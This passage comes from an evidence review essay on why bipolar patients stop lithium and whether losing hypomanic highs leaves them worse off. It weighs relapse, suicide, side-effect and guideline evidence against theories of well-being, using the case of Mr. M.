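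The four headings add up to 97 of 561 episodes, or about 17%. If the assumption about headings is right, missed highs were a recorded reason in at most about 17% of episodes. The real share is presumably a good deal lower, because one episode can appear under two headings and many people refuse a drug or dispute a diagnosis for reasons unrelated to euphoria. "Feeling well" also covers people in an ordinary mood who think they are cured, and it may cover some who stopped when their mood was already rising and so were not missing a high.

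A doctor's decision to stop lithium because of failing kidneys doesn't reflect what patients want, so it is fairer to count only the 334 episodes in which the patient chose to stop. The ceiling then rises to 28%. It is about the same in both diagnostic groups, but outright refusal is more common in the bipolar I group and blunting is more common in the bipolar II group.

The assumption could be wrong, and adding the 22 episodes with miscellaneous psychiatric reasons would raise the overall upper limit from 17% to 21%. A patient who wanted to be high might also have stopped turning up for blood tests (38 episodes, counted separately) or told his doctor that lithium did nothing for him (part of the 116 episodes involving lack of effect).

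A more serious worry is that the motive went unrecorded. Öhlund and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may note the problems they find most relevant and so understate what concerns patients. Patients also have reason to be selective, because a doctor is more likely to argue with someone who wants to be manic again than with someone whose drug causes diarrhea. Men were also twice as likely as women to stop without consulting a doctor first, and in those cases the doctor could learn the reason only afterward, if at all. The 17% is therefore an upper limit on how often Swedish doctors recorded the motive, and the share of patients who had it could be higher.

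In *Reasons for discontinuing and restarting lithium multiple times*, Truedson, Vallianatou and colleagues (2025) studied the London records of 123 people who had stopped lithium at least three times in eleven years. They attributed 77% of the first stops to psychiatric reasons and about 20% to physical side effects, nearly the reverse of the Swedish pattern. But for 63 of the 123 first stops, the records gave no specific reason. Often the patient had just stopped taking the drug or lost contact with the service. The researchers assumed these stops had a psychiatric cause, such as poor insight (a patient's failure to recognize the illness or the need for treatment), because a doctor would probably have mentioned a physical side effect.

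That assumption may be reasonable for separating psychiatric causes from physical ones, but it doesn't show what the patients wanted. The London headings closest to the four Swedish ones are refusal, feeling well, disagreement with the diagnosis, and sedation or numbness. Together they account for 21 first stops, which happens to be 17% again. If any of the 63 unexplained stops could also have been about missed highs, the maximum rises to 84 of 123, or 68%. The share of patients who stopped because they missed the highs could therefore be anywhere from almost none to about two-thirds, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

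These patients were also unusual. They made up about 4% of the 2,888 whose records the researchers screened, and four-fifths had bipolar I or schizoaffective disorder. Truedson and colleagues say that the results do not extend to everyone who stops lithium. If some people do stop because they want to be high again, they might be found in a group that keeps quitting and restarting, but researchers would have to ask patients about their reasons. Vague labels are a problem in other research too. *Towards a Safe and Effective Lithium Therapeutic Range for Older Adults*, a 2026 review, includes a study that listed "noncompliance" as the reason for 26.5% of the patients who stopped, which doesn't explain why they stopped.

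### Missing a high and disliking a dulled ordinary mood

A patient who complains that lithium has taken something away from him may mean that his ordinary days have become flat and slow, not that he misses his highs. Carlat's patient who felt "slightly underwater" on too much lithium had this kind of complaint. When patients ask whether a drug will take away their creativity, Parker recommends finding out whether they mean the extra creativity of an elevated state or the creativity they have all the time.

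The extra creativity that most patients report may partly be greater productivity. One of Parker's patients, in her last year of school, had eight weeks to write six essays. She wrote them all in three days while hypomanic, hardly slept, and received top grades. Parker has no doubt her mood increased her output, but he thinks energy, enthusiasm and some grandiosity could explain the increase without any gain in creativity. He also cites Jamison's study of 47 eminent British writers and artists, 89% of whom had been through intense, highly productive episodes. The changes they reported most often were in enthusiasm, energy and self-confidence, and euphoria ranked sixth.

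Dulling in an ordinary mood is a side effect, and there is fair evidence that lithium can cause it. In 1971 the psychiatrists Polatin and Fieve reported that creative patients experienced lithium as a brake on their drive and their ability to express themselves. Parker and his colleagues later compared lithium with lamotrigine in bipolar II over 20 weeks. Half of the patients who completed the trial on lithium had severe cognitive side effects, such as slowed thinking, poor memory or trouble finding words, even though their lithium levels were within the intended range. From this and other research, Parker ranks lithium as the riskiest mood stabilizer for thinking, followed by carbamazepine and then valproate, and he considers lamotrigine essentially free of the problem. He found very little evidence about creativity itself. The only relevant comparison of two drugs favored valproate over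 lithium, and it involved seven patients.

In the best-known study of creative work on lithium, *Artistic Productivity and Lithium Prophylaxis in Manic-Depressive Illness*, Schou (1979) questioned just 24 artists, all of whose episodes lithium had prevented or made much milder. Twelve said they had become more productive on lithium, six noticed no change and six had become less productive. (*Creativity and mental health*, a later study of writers and musicians, mistakenly reverses the figures, reporting 12 artists hindered and six helped.) The gains make sense, since a painter who no longer loses months to depression or a hospital stay has more time to paint. But because Schou chose artists for whom lithium had worked, the sample was less likely to include those who had quit because their work suffered. Even in this favorable group, a quarter became less productive. Schou thought the effect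 might depend on the severity of the illness, individual sensitivity and whether the artist habitually made use of manic episodes.

Creativity tests have not shown that people lose much by coming down from a high, but they are a poor measure of what artists care about. In *Creativity in bipolar disorder*, da Cruz, Camelo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 12 studies and concluded that manic or hypomanic patients did not differ in creativity from patients in an ordinary mood, while depressed patients did worse. Only one of the 12 studies compared manic or hypomanic patients with patients in an ordinary mood. The most common test in the review counts a preference for complex, asymmetrical figures as a sign of creativity, which does not measure what a novelist loses when she can no longer write through the night.

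In a Finnish study of 33,131 people with bipolar disorder, 11.3% of lithium prescriptions went uncollected, compared with at least 14% for the other mood stabilizers, according to *Surprise Result for Adherence in Bipolar Disorder* (Evans, 2023). If dulling drove large numbers of people off their drugs, lithium should have had the highest rate. The comparison may make lithium look more acceptable to patients than it is, because doctors choose who receives it and people who can't tolerate it may already have switched to another drug. Some people also collect their lithium but don't take it.

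The Swedish estimate also depends on the distinction between a missed high and a dulled mood. If all 31 episodes of emotional blunting were complaints about feeling dulled on ordinary days, the upper limit for missed highs falls from 17% to about 12% (66 of 561 episodes). A doctor can do much more about dulling than about missed highs, because she can lower the dose or switch drugs to reduce dulling, but preventing the highs is the purpose of the treatment.

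Lowering the dose will not always reveal which complaint the patient had. In a trial that Jamison described in her talk, patients with lower lithium levels had fewer side effects and took the drug more reliably, but they also relapsed more often. So a patient who feels sharper on a lower dose may have lost a side effect, or his mood may have begun to rise, and for the first few days he and his doctor could struggle to tell which.

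## What harm follows an elevated state, and how much of it do drugs prevent?

Clinicians who urge a patient to stay on lithium argue that a high can wreck the patient's finances or marriage while it lasts, that depression tends to follow it, that a mild high can grow into mania, that every episode may make the next more likely, and that people with bipolar disorder die by suicide far more often than other people. They rarely claim that the highs felt bad. The evidence for some of their arguments is much better than for others, and most of the good evidence concerns mania, not hypomania.

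### Damage while the episode lasts

Mania is harmful partly by definition, but the size of the harm is hard to measure. The evidence on overspending, reckless sex and broken relationships comes mostly from the accounts of patients, relatives and clinicians, and there are few good estimates of how much harm an average manic episode does.

The evidence on work and social life is better. In *Psychosocial disability in the course of bipolar I and II disorders* (2005), the psychiatrist Lewis Judd and his colleagues followed patients for many years, comparing their symptoms with how well they were functioning at the time. In people with bipolar I, most increases in the severity of manic symptoms came with worse functioning.

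Two studies used Sweden's national registers to examine accidents and violence. *Comorbidities and Mortality in Bipolar Disorder* (Crump et al., 2013) found that people with the diagnosis were more likely than others to die of unintentional injuries. *Bipolar Disorder and Violent Crime* (Fazel et al., 2010) found that 8.4% of people with bipolar disorder committed a violent crime after their diagnosis, compared with 3.5% of the general population. Most of the difference came from people who also misused alcohol or drugs. Those who didn't were hardly more violent than their siblings. Neither study compared people's elevated periods with the rest of their lives, so it is unclear how much of the extra risk comes from mania.

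### How much of the time patients are high

Full mania takes up a small part of most patients' lives. *The Long-term Natural History of the Weekly Symptomatic Status* (Judd, Akiskal and colleagues, 2002) followed 146 people with bipolar I for an average of almost 13 years. Interviewers saw them every six months at first, then yearly, and reconstructed their symptoms week by week. *A prospective investigation of the natural history* (2003) used the same approach for 86 people with bipolar II.

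| Share of weeks | Bipolar I | Bipolar II |
|---|---|---|
| No mood symptoms | 53% | 46% |
| Depressive symptoms | 32% | 50% |
| Elevated symptoms | 9% | 1.3% |
| Both kinds (mixed or rapidly alternating) | 6% | 2.3% |

In an average year, a person with bipolar I had depressive symptoms for about 17 weeks and elevated symptoms for just under five. A person with bipolar II had depressive symptoms for half the year and elevated symptoms for about five days. Most of the symptoms were mild. The bipolar I group reached the threshold for mania in only 2.3% of weeks, or about eight days a year, though a person can spend all their savings in that time.

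The figures come from patients ill enough to be treated at a university hospital, and they reflect whatever treatment those patients were getting. They also depend on memory, and people tend to forget or deny hypomania in particular, so the 1.3% is probably too low. But even if the interviewers missed four out of every five hypomanic weeks, the bipolar II group would still have been depressed nearly eight times as often as they were hypomanic. *Bipolar depression* cites a less extreme result for bipolar II, from a review of 15 studies with 3,582 patients, in which people with bipolar II were depressed 36% of the time and people with bipolar I 31%.

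A patient with bipolar II could ask why her doctor wants to take away five good days a year when her problem is the six bad months. The doctor has a good answer only if preventing the good days also reduces the bad months, or if the drug that reduces the bad months also removes the good days as a side effect.

### A mild high may improve functioning

The best evidence against treating every high comes from Judd's own group. Their 2005 paper on disability covered 158 people with bipolar I and 133 with bipolar II. In both groups, functioning worsened with each increase in the severity of depression. But in bipolar II, the mildest elevated symptoms were not disabling, and Judd and colleagues concluded that these symptoms might even improve functioning.

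Interviewers made these ratings, so unlike Parker's figures on functioning, the finding doesn't depend only on patients' fond memories. But the interviewers still relied heavily on what patients told them. The finding also covers only symptoms below the threshold for hypomania, such as a few days of unusual energy and confidence. The extra energy may result from work going well rather than cause it. And a month of good functioning can still lead to a bad month.

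### Does a mild high become a dangerous one?

In bipolar I, mild elevation often develops into mania. Of the 126 patients in Judd and colleagues' sample who had any weeks of elevated symptoms, 61 had weeks at all three levels of severity (below hypomania, hypomania and mania). Even during manic episodes, patients were at full manic severity in only about a fifth of the weeks. A person with bipolar I who feels pleasantly energetic may therefore be in the early part of a mania. The psychiatrists Athanasios Koukopoulos and Nassir Ghaemi report that even very sudden manias usually follow days or weeks of milder excitement, which lithium can often control. Someone who has been manic before therefore has good reason to act early.

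The risk that hypomania will become mania is a weaker reason for treatment in bipolar II, where at least 85% of people never have a manic episode, according to PsychDB. Doctors also can't easily tell from a hypomania's length whether it is dangerous. *A prospective investigation of the natural history* found no significant difference on any measure between people whose hypomanias lasted two to six days and people whose hypomanias lasted a week or more.

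### Does each episode make the illness worse?

Many psychiatrists suspect that mood episodes leave the brain more vulnerable to further ones, an idea known as kindling. If they are right, even a high that does no harm at the time could lead to more episodes years later. Kessing and colleagues (1998), in *Recurrence in Affective Disorder*, found in Danish hospital records that the risk of another episode rose with the number of previous episodes.

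People with a severe form of the illness have more episodes from the start. By the time researchers look at patients with five or six episodes, most of the mild cases have dropped out of the comparison, and the remaining patients would relapse quickly even if the earlier episodes had changed nothing. Judd and colleagues found that the number of earlier episodes did not predict how much of the follow-up a patient spent ill, contrary to what kindling would suggest. Patients did worse if the episode that brought them into the study was long, purely depressive or mixed, and better if it was purely manic. With 146 patients, the researchers could have missed a modest kindling effect, but their results give little reason to think that elated episodes in particular worsen the future course of the illness.

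### Does mania cause the depression that follows it?

Depression often follows mania. In *From fire to ashes*, Salmeron, Mena and colleagues (2025) followed 46 patients admitted to a Barcelona hospital with mania, and 17 of them (37%) had a depressive episode within six months of discharge. The study had no comparison group, though, and people with bipolar disorder are depressed so often that some of the 17 would presumably have become depressed in any six-month period.

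Koukopoulos and Ghaemi (2008) go much further in *The primacy of mania*, arguing that depression is a consequence of mania. They compare mania to a fire and depression to its ash. If they are right, psychiatrists should concentrate on preventing the excitement that comes before depression rather than on trying to lift depression directly.

Doctors first used lithium against mania and only later discovered that it also prevented depressions, though it has never worked especially well on a depression that has already begun. The same pattern recurred with epilepsy drugs and antipsychotics. Koukopoulos and Ghaemi think the simplest explanation is that these drugs prevent depression by preventing mania. In Koukopoulos's patients in Rome, when lithium failed to suppress the manias, the depressions after them were unchanged. When it made the manias milder, the depressions became shorter, and when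 it prevented the manias, no depressions followed.

These observations fit the theory well, but the Rome group did not assign patients to treatments at random. In patients who respond well to lithium, the drug might simply work against both mania and depression. Koukopoulos and Ghaemi concede that no single piece of their evidence proves the theory and that a selective review can support almost any idea.

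The theory also has to explain why so many people become depressed first. *Depression Preceding Diagnosis of Bipolar Disorder* reports that in every study it covers, more than half of patients began with a depression. Researchers who watched for the first signs in the children of bipolar parents and other people at high risk also found that depression usually came first. Koukopoulos and Ghaemi reply that people forget their hypomanias, and that what looks like a first depression often follows a period of anxiety, stress and poor sleep, which they call a "hypomanic equivalent". This makes the theory much harder to refute, because nearly everyone who becomes depressed has been stressed or slept badly beforehand. It also makes the theory less relevant to patients who miss their highs, because they don't miss being anxious and sleeping badly.

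Rogers, Mirams and Patel (2015), in *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder*, argue the reverse, that depression causes mania. A nerve pathway that loses its normal input can become oversensitive, which may be why some people feel pain in an amputated limb. They suggest that a long depression similarly deprives the brain's pleasure pathways of input, so that a small pleasure later triggers an enormous response. They point out that depression usually comes first and takes up more of the patient's time. The order is decent evidence for their hypothesis, but the amount of time is not, because a short cause can have a long effect. Their mechanism is speculative, and they admit that it doesn't easily explain mixed states or people whose first episode is manic.

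A third possibility is that the same underlying fault produces both mania and depression. Cochran, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Testing frameworks for personalizing bipolar disorder*, analyzed 178 patients' ratings of their own symptoms, made every two months for at least four years. They found no convincing evidence of a regular cycle, and patients' manic and depressive scores were only weakly opposed. On average, a patient who was depressed had a 15% chance of also scoring as manic, compared with 23% when not depressed. Cochran and colleagues propose that the mood of people with bipolar disorder is easily pushed up or down and slow to return to normal. This fits poorly with the idea that one mood regularly produces the other, but a rating every two months could easily miss a two-week high followed by a crash.

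Family studies give some support to a partly shared cause. Kendler, Sundquist and colleagues (2026), in *The risk for major depression and bipolar disorder in the offspring*, used data on nearly 290,000 Swedes whose parents had depression or bipolar I. Having one bipolar parent raised the risk of major depression by about as much as having one depressed parent (53% and 64%). It raised the risk of bipolar disorder much more than having a depressed parent did. A simple reading is that bipolar parents pass on a tendency to depression as well as a tendency to mania. Many of the children with depression have presumably never been manic, so mania can't have caused their depression. *The structure of mania* cites two other family studies that suggest people inherit mania and depression independently. If they do, preventing mania would not help with depression.

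### How researchers could settle it

Koukopoulos and Ghaemi propose several tests. They predict that the gap between a mania and the next depression will be shorter than the gap between a depression and the next mania. They also predict that mood stabilizers will be no better than placebo for a "pure" depression, with no trace of anxiety or excitement, but will prevent depressions better than antidepressants do, even in people who have never been manic.

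None of these tests would clearly show whether the high causes the low, as the theory holds, or whether both have a shared cause. An unstable mood system could swing quickly from high to low and slowly back again without the high causing the low. And if lithium prevents depression, it may do so by correcting a fault that causes both states.

A better test would use a drug that blocks elevated states and has no direct effect on depression, but no drug is known to be that selective. Researchers would give it to half of a group of patients who were well, follow everyone for years, and count the depressive episodes. If mania causes depression, the treated patients should have fewer episodes than the untreated ones, but if both come from a shared cause that the drug doesn't affect, the two groups should have about as many.

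Most maintenance trials of lithium followed each patient only until the first new episode, so when someone on placebo became manic, the researchers usually did not record whether a depression followed. Most of the depressions they did record came without a new mania before them. If lithium prevented some of those, it must have done so by some means other than preventing mania, unless it was suppressing an excitement too mild for anyone to notice. This is modest evidence against Koukopoulos and Ghaemi.

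The dispute matters to the patient with five good days and six bad months. If the highs cause the lows, she has a strong reason to give them up. Koukopoulos and Ghaemi say that reducing depression may require reducing hypomanic excitement, even though patients enjoy it. If the highs and lows share a cause, she needs a drug that treats the depressions, and losing the highs is closer to a side effect. She might then prefer lamotrigine, which does more to prevent depression than mania. On present evidence, a shared cause seems more likely than the highs causing the lows, though mania could still make some depressions worse through debt, shame and exhaustion.

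### What lithium prevents

Severus, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Lithium for prevention of mood episodes in bipolar disorders*, combined seven trials that randomly assigned 1,580 patients to lithium or placebo for up to two years. They report relative risks, where 0.5 would mean that people on lithium had half the risk of people on placebo. An earlier version of the review, by Geddes and colleagues (2004), covered fewer patients but shows more clearly how often people relapsed.

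| New episode | Relapsed on placebo (2004) | Relapsed on lithium (2004) | Relative risk on lithium (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 60% | 40% | 0.66 (likely range 0.53 to 0.82) |
| Manic or hypomanic | 24% | 14% | 0.52 (0.38 to 0.71) |
| Depressive | 32% | 25% | 0.78 (0.59 to 1.03) |

For every five people who took lithium for a year or two, it prevented a relapse in one. Two relapsed anyway, and two would have stayed well without it. Lithium is clearly effective, but a patient who takes it as prescribed still has a substantial chance of another episode.

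Lithium's effect on mania is well established, but its effect on depression is less certain because the likely range just includes no effect. A different statistical method, which assumes that the drug has the same true effect in every trial, gives a clearer benefit (0.73, with a range of 0.60 to 0.88). Severus and colleagues think the trials may underestimate the effect on depression, because most participants had recently been manic, which made them more likely to relapse into mania.

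People on lithium were also about a third more likely to leave a trial for reasons other than a new episode, such as side effects. Part of this difference is an artifact, since someone who relapses in the second month can't drop out in the sixth. Counting both kinds of failure together avoids this problem, and by that measure patients on lithium were 69% more likely to finish the trial without relapsing or leaving.

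Nearly all of this evidence comes from bipolar I. Only two of the seven trials were about bipolar II, with 22 and 81 participants, some of whom took other drugs. So a doctor who tells a patient with bipolar II that lithium will prevent her hypomanias is relying largely on its effects in people with bipolar I.

### Why stopping can provoke a relapse

People who stop lithium suddenly often become ill soon afterwards. Suppes and colleagues (1991), in *Risk of Recurrence Following Discontinuation of Lithium Treatment in Bipolar Disorder*, pooled 14 studies and found that more than half of the new episodes came within about ten weeks of stopping. The early relapses are mostly manic. The usual explanation is a rebound, in which the brain's adaptation to lithium outlasts the drug for a while and pushes mood upward. Nobody has established the exact mechanism, but a sharp fall in blood levels appears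 to be riskier than a gradual one.

Trials that take people who are doing well on lithium and switch half of them to placebo can overstate the drug's benefit, because stopping lithium suddenly may itself cause relapses. Suppose that 40 out of 100 patients would relapse within a year without treatment, and that sudden withdrawal makes another 20 relapse, for a total of 60 on placebo. If 40 out of 100 patients who stayed on lithium also relapsed, the drug would seem to have prevented 20 relapses when it had prevented none.

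The British psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff has argued that lithium's reputation rests on trials whose patients had already been taking it. Her criticism is fair for several of the early trials. Severus and colleagues responded by excluding trials in which patients had already been well on lithium for at least two months, but this did not completely remove the problem. In the oldest trial they kept, from 1973, every patient had been stabilized on lithium beforehand. In three others, between about a fifth and a third of patients had recently taken it, and the researchers tapered it over two or three weeks.

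The largest trial, with 1,172 patients, is better evidence against Moncrieff. All the patients had first become stable on quetiapine. The researchers then switched some to lithium and others to placebo. Both groups stopped quetiapine, so withdrawal can't easily explain why the lithium group did better. But the analysis left out 54 of the 418 people assigned to lithium because their blood levels had not been properly monitored. If those 54 did badly, the result overstates lithium's benefit.

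Goodwin (1994), in *Recurrence of Mania after Lithium Withdrawal*, calculated that someone who takes lithium for less than about two years and then stops may end up no better off, or worse off, than if he had never started. More than half of the Swedish patients in Öhlund and colleagues' records stopped at least once. A patient who stops to get a pleasant hypomania back may instead get a mania that the withdrawal helped to cause. Doctors should explain these risks before prescribing lithium to a patient who isn't sure that he wants to give up his highs.

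### Suicide

Crump and colleagues found that Swedish women with bipolar disorder died by suicide about ten times as often as the rest of the population, and men about eight times as often. But people rarely attempt suicide in a purely euphoric state. In *Differences in Incidence of Suicide Attempts During Phases of Bipolar I and II Disorders*, Valtonen and colleagues (2008) followed 191 Finnish patients for 18 months. Suicide attempts were 18 times as frequent during major depression, and 37 times as frequent during mixed states, as during other phases of the illness. The risk of suicide is therefore a strong reason to prevent depressions and mixed states, but it is a reason to prevent euphoric highs only if they lead to one of these.

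Researchers now dispute whether lithium prevents suicide. *Lithium in the Prevention of Suicide in Mood Disorders* (Cipriani et al., 2013) pooled randomized trials and estimated that lithium reduced the odds of suicide by 87% compared with placebo. The estimate is based on very few deaths, so the true effect could be much smaller. *Effects of Lithium on Suicide and Suicidal Behaviour* (Nabi et al., 2022) pooled 12 trials and found suicide rates of 0.2% on lithium and 0.4% on placebo or ordinary care. Chance could easily explain the difference, but there were too few deaths to rule out a large benefit.

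Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Lithium Treatment in the Prevention of Repeat Suicide-Related Outcomes*, ran the largest trial designed to test whether lithium prevents suicidal behavior. They recruited 519 US veterans with depression or bipolar disorder who had recently survived a suicidal crisis, and added lithium or placebo to their usual treatment for a year. They counted suicides, attempts, and hospital admissions to prevent a suicide. Of the veterans on lithium, 65 (25.5%) had at least one such event, compared with 62 (23.5%) on placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early because continuing was very unlikely to show a benefit.

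Defenders of lithium reply that most of the veterans had depression without any elevated states, that their lithium levels were low, and that many did not take the drug consistently. These are reasonable objections to applying the result to someone with bipolar I who takes a full dose. But the trial makes it hard to argue that adding lithium gives quick protection to high-risk patients in general. Observational studies continue to find fewer suicides among people who take lithium, but people who take it reliably and attend blood tests may be at lower risk for other reasons.

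### What lithium does to the body

Lithium commonly causes thirst, frequent urination and weight gain, as well as the diarrhea and tremor that lead some patients to stop taking it. McKnight and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence on its slower effects in *Lithium Toxicity Profile*. People taking lithium had nearly six times the odds of an underactive thyroid, their kidneys were worse at concentrating urine, and their blood calcium tended to be higher. Kidney failure was rare, affecting about 0.5% of patients, but more common than in the general population.

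Too much lithium is poisonous. In adults generally, it prevents episodes at blood levels of about 0.6 to 1.2 millimoles per liter. *Towards a Safe and Effective Lithium Therapeutic Range for Older Adults* links levels of 0.82 to 1.00 in people over 60 to more side effects or early signs of poisoning, and levels of 1.20 to 1.25 to toxicity, which can lead to coma and dialysis. Common drugs for blood pressure and pain can raise lithium levels unexpectedly. The review recommends lower targets for older patients.

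The same review argues that lithium is safer than its reputation suggests and that the fall in lithium prescriptions in many countries is a mistake. It cites research in which well-monitored patients on lithium had no more chronic kidney disease than patients on other drugs for bipolar disorder, and no higher risk of dementia. These findings are reassuring to someone choosing between lithium and valproate, but less so to someone choosing between lithium and no drug, because the other drugs can cause harm too.

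Whether a mood stabilizer is worth taking depends on the patient's illness. Someone with bipolar I who has been hospitalized twice in three years can expect a large benefit from a drug that halves the risk of mania. But a patient with bipolar II whose hypomanias are short and harmless would accept thirst, blood tests and some risk to the kidneys mainly for less certain protection against depression.

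### What the guidelines recommend

The guideline that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) first issued in 2014 recommends the same acute treatment for mania and hypomania. If a person develops either and is not already taking an antipsychotic or mood stabilizer, NICE recommends offering an antipsychotic (haloperidol, olanzapine, quetiapine or risperidone). The doctor should take into account what the patient prefers and anything the patient wrote in advance. For long-term treatment, NICE recommends lithium first. When a patient stops lithium, it advises reducing the dose over at least four weeks, and preferably three months.

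The Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) distinguishes mania from hypomania more clearly in its 2018 guideline. It expects doctors to treat mania and ranks the drugs for it using many trials. It notes that there are few good trials for hypomania and relies on clinical experience, which suggests that drugs for mania also work for hypomania. It advises doctors to consider these drugs when hypomania is frequent, severe or impairing enough to need treatment. Its first choices for maintenance treatment of bipolar II are quetiapine, lithium and lamotrigine. These choices make sense because patients with bipolar II are depressed for most of the time they are ill.

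Under the Canadian wording, a doctor could reasonably leave mild, infrequent hypomania untreated while treating the depressions. A British doctor who followed NICE strictly would offer an antipsychotic for the same hypomania, though the patient could refuse it.

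## Is a patient worse off without the euphoria?

A doctor can learn from a guideline which drug is likely to prevent an episode, but not whether a patient is better off without an episode he would have enjoyed. That depends on well-being, the philosophers' term for what makes a life good for the person living it. Moore, Hope and Fulford (1994), in *Mild Mania and Well-Being*, applied the three main theories of well-being to one patient and concluded that none dealt adequately with his case.

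### The case of Mr. M.

The patient, referred to as Mr. M., had mild mania, roughly what psychiatrists now call hypomania. He refused medication during some periods and was willing to take it during others. His goals, including what he wanted from his life as a whole, were radically different on medication than off it.

Mr. M.'s goals changed with his treatment, so nobody could use them as a fixed standard for judging it. If he had disliked his drugs but kept the same goals, his doctor could have asked which treatment served those goals best.

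His doctor could not easily dismiss the elevated state as madness either. In *Personal Identity and Psychiatric Illness* (1995), Hope describes a man with a very similar history who, by the traditional criteria, was not incompetent to make decisions while manic. Hope adds that people probably would not have recognized the man's manic state as abnormal without another state to compare it with.

To see what each theory implies, suppose that on lithium Mr. M. wants to keep his job as an accountant, stay married and pay off the house. Off lithium, he wants to write plays, and the job and the house bore him.

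### Adding up the pleasure

*The Elements of Well-Being* defines hedonism as the theory that well-being consists in pleasures minus pains. On this view, lithium can help or harm Mr. M. only by changing his balance of pleasure and pain. Moore, Hope and Fulford reject hedonism as a guide to his case because mild mania increases pleasure, which seems to commit a hedonist to leaving him untreated.

The conclusion that a patient is worse off without the euphoria follows only if the high is all that changes. A hedonist cares about the balance of good and bad feeling over a whole life, which for many patients includes long depressions. The following invented calculation scores each of a man's next 100 weeks from −10 (as bad as he can feel) to +10 (as good as he can feel).

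| | Untreated | Points | Treated | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 50 weeks at +2 | +100 | 80 weeks at +1.5 | +120 |
| Depressed | 40 weeks at −5 | −200 | 18 weeks at −5 | −90 |
| Elevated | 10 weeks at +8 | +80 | 2 weeks at +8 | +16 |
| Total | 100 weeks | −20 | 100 weeks | +46 |

The treated man's well weeks score slightly lower because some patients find that lithium dulls them. According to *Lithium side effects and toxicity*, bipolar patients name mental slowness as the side effect most likely to make them stop the drug, but some of the slowness may come from the illness.

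By a hedonist measure, the man in this example is 66 points better off with treatment. He loses 64 points of euphoria, but he avoids 110 points of depression and gains 20 from the extra well weeks. More intense highs would not change the result. Even if every elevated week scored +10, his total would be 50 with treatment and 0 without it.

Without the depressions, the untreated man has 90 well weeks at +2 and 10 elevated weeks at +8, for a total of 260. Treated, he has 100 well weeks at +1.5, for a total of 150. On a hedonist count, treatment now leaves him 110 points worse off. Of those points, 60 come from the lost euphoria and 50 from the dulling of his ordinary weeks, which a doctor might be able to reduce by changing the dose or the drug.

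So the result depends mainly on how many weeks of depression the drug prevents. If each of those weeks becomes a well week and the rest of the table stays the same, the drug has to prevent at least 12 of the 40 weeks to leave the patient better off. The assumed figure in the table is 22.

That is a generous assumption. In the trials that Severus and colleagues combined, lithium reduced the risk of a manic or hypomanic episode by 48% and the risk of a depressive episode by 22%. These figures measure the risk of having an episode, not the time spent in one, but suppose the man's elevated and depressed weeks fell by the same percentages. He would have about 64 well weeks, 31 depressed weeks and 5 elevated weeks. His total would be −19, almost the same as the −20 without treatment. If lithium prevents more depression than the trials found, as Severus and colleagues suspect, treatment would again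 give him the better total.

The score for the elevated weeks is also generous. *Autonomy as an Ideal for Neuro-Atypical Agency* (Porter, 2023), a philosophical study of bipolar disorder, distinguishes optimistic, celebratory and angry moods within mania. If four of the ten elevated weeks were angry ones at −4, the ten weeks would contribute 32 points instead of 80. That strengthens the case for treating the man who also has depressions, but the man without them would still do better untreated, by 212 points to 150.

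People also find it hard to rate their own moods. Kriegel points out in *Mood and Wellbeing* that moods tend to stay in the background of experience, where people overlook them. He recalls that he only noticed how anxious he had been when he first smoked opium and the anxiety vanished. Unlike the hidden anxiety that Taniuchi describes, this was a feeling Kriegel had but paid no attention to, so a hedonist has to count it. A patient could likewise overrate a tense high or underrate the quiet contentment of an ordinary week on lithium.

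A hundred weeks may also be too short a period. A few weeks of reckless spending can leave debts that make hundreds of later weeks a little worse, and a hedonist has to count them all. But hedonism about well-being counts only the patient's own feelings. If his wife is miserable during his highs, that may be a strong moral reason for him to accept treatment, but it does not make him worse off unless it affects how he feels.

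The pleasantness of mild mania therefore doesn't show that a hedonist would leave it untreated. If Mr. M. had highs with few depressions or other costs, then hedonism does imply, as Moore, Hope and Fulford say, that he is better off untreated. But a hedonist could accept that conclusion. Calling it a mistake assumes that he would be better off on medication, which is the question the theory was supposed to help settle.

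Some hedonists do accept it. *Hypomania and the Hedonistic Imperative*, an article from the think tank IEET, quotes the British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. Pearce complains that medication can push an elevated mood down to a duller "normal" one, and calls today's standards of mental health "just pathologically low". On his view, the weeks at +2 are the ones that need improving. This is a reason to look for a safe way to raise everyone's mood, but a poor reason for a patient to stop taking lithium now if his untreated illness will bring him 40 weeks of depression.

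### Giving Mr. M. what he wants

According to desire theories, how well a person's life goes depends entirely on whether their desires are fulfilled or frustrated (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023, *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*). This seems to respect Mr. M. more than adding up his pleasures does, because it judges his life by his own goals. But his goals change, so a doctor who always did what he currently wanted would treat him when he was willing, stop when he refused, and start again when he changed his mind. Moore, Hope and Fulford object that desire theories therefore imply that endlessly starting and stopping treatment would be best for him.

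The objection works against a theory that counts only what Mr. M. wants at the moment, but it is less convincing against one that counts his long-term desires, because the cycle frustrates those. In the invented version, he starts a play, goes back on lithium and loses interest in the play. He returns to his accounts, and a year later he walks out of the job. He never finishes a play or pays off the house. If his long-term desires matter, he would probably do better to choose one of the two lives and stick to it.

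The theory still does not identify which life he should choose. He could fulfill most of his desires in either one, because each would largely determine what he desired. If he stays on lithium for good, he will rarely want to write plays, and if he stays off it, he will seldom care about the house.

A desire theorist might compare a patient's life with and without the euphoria by counting fulfilled desires and giving more weight to the strong ones, but this would give an elevated state too much credit. A state that produces many strong and easily satisfied desires would score very well on this count. Porter retells a story from Jamison's memoir about a manic spending spree in London, when Jamison bought twenty Penguin paperbacks because she thought it would be nice if the penguins could form a colony. The purchase fulfilled her desire, but it is hard to believe that every such purchase made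 her life better.

Porter argues that people in mania experience ordinary reasons for doing something as demands that leave no room for deliberation. He quotes the actress Carrie Fisher, who wrote that "every impulse feels like an edict from the Vatican". In a later paper, *Mania, Urgency, and the Structure of Agency* (2024), he grants that this urgency can make people less reliable as agents. If he is right, the strength of a manic desire partly reflects the state the person is in, and someone can desperately want a thing that doesn't matter much to him. That is a good reason to give little weight to the penguins, but not to dismiss the plays if Mr. M. wants to write them every time he is off lithium and works at them for months.

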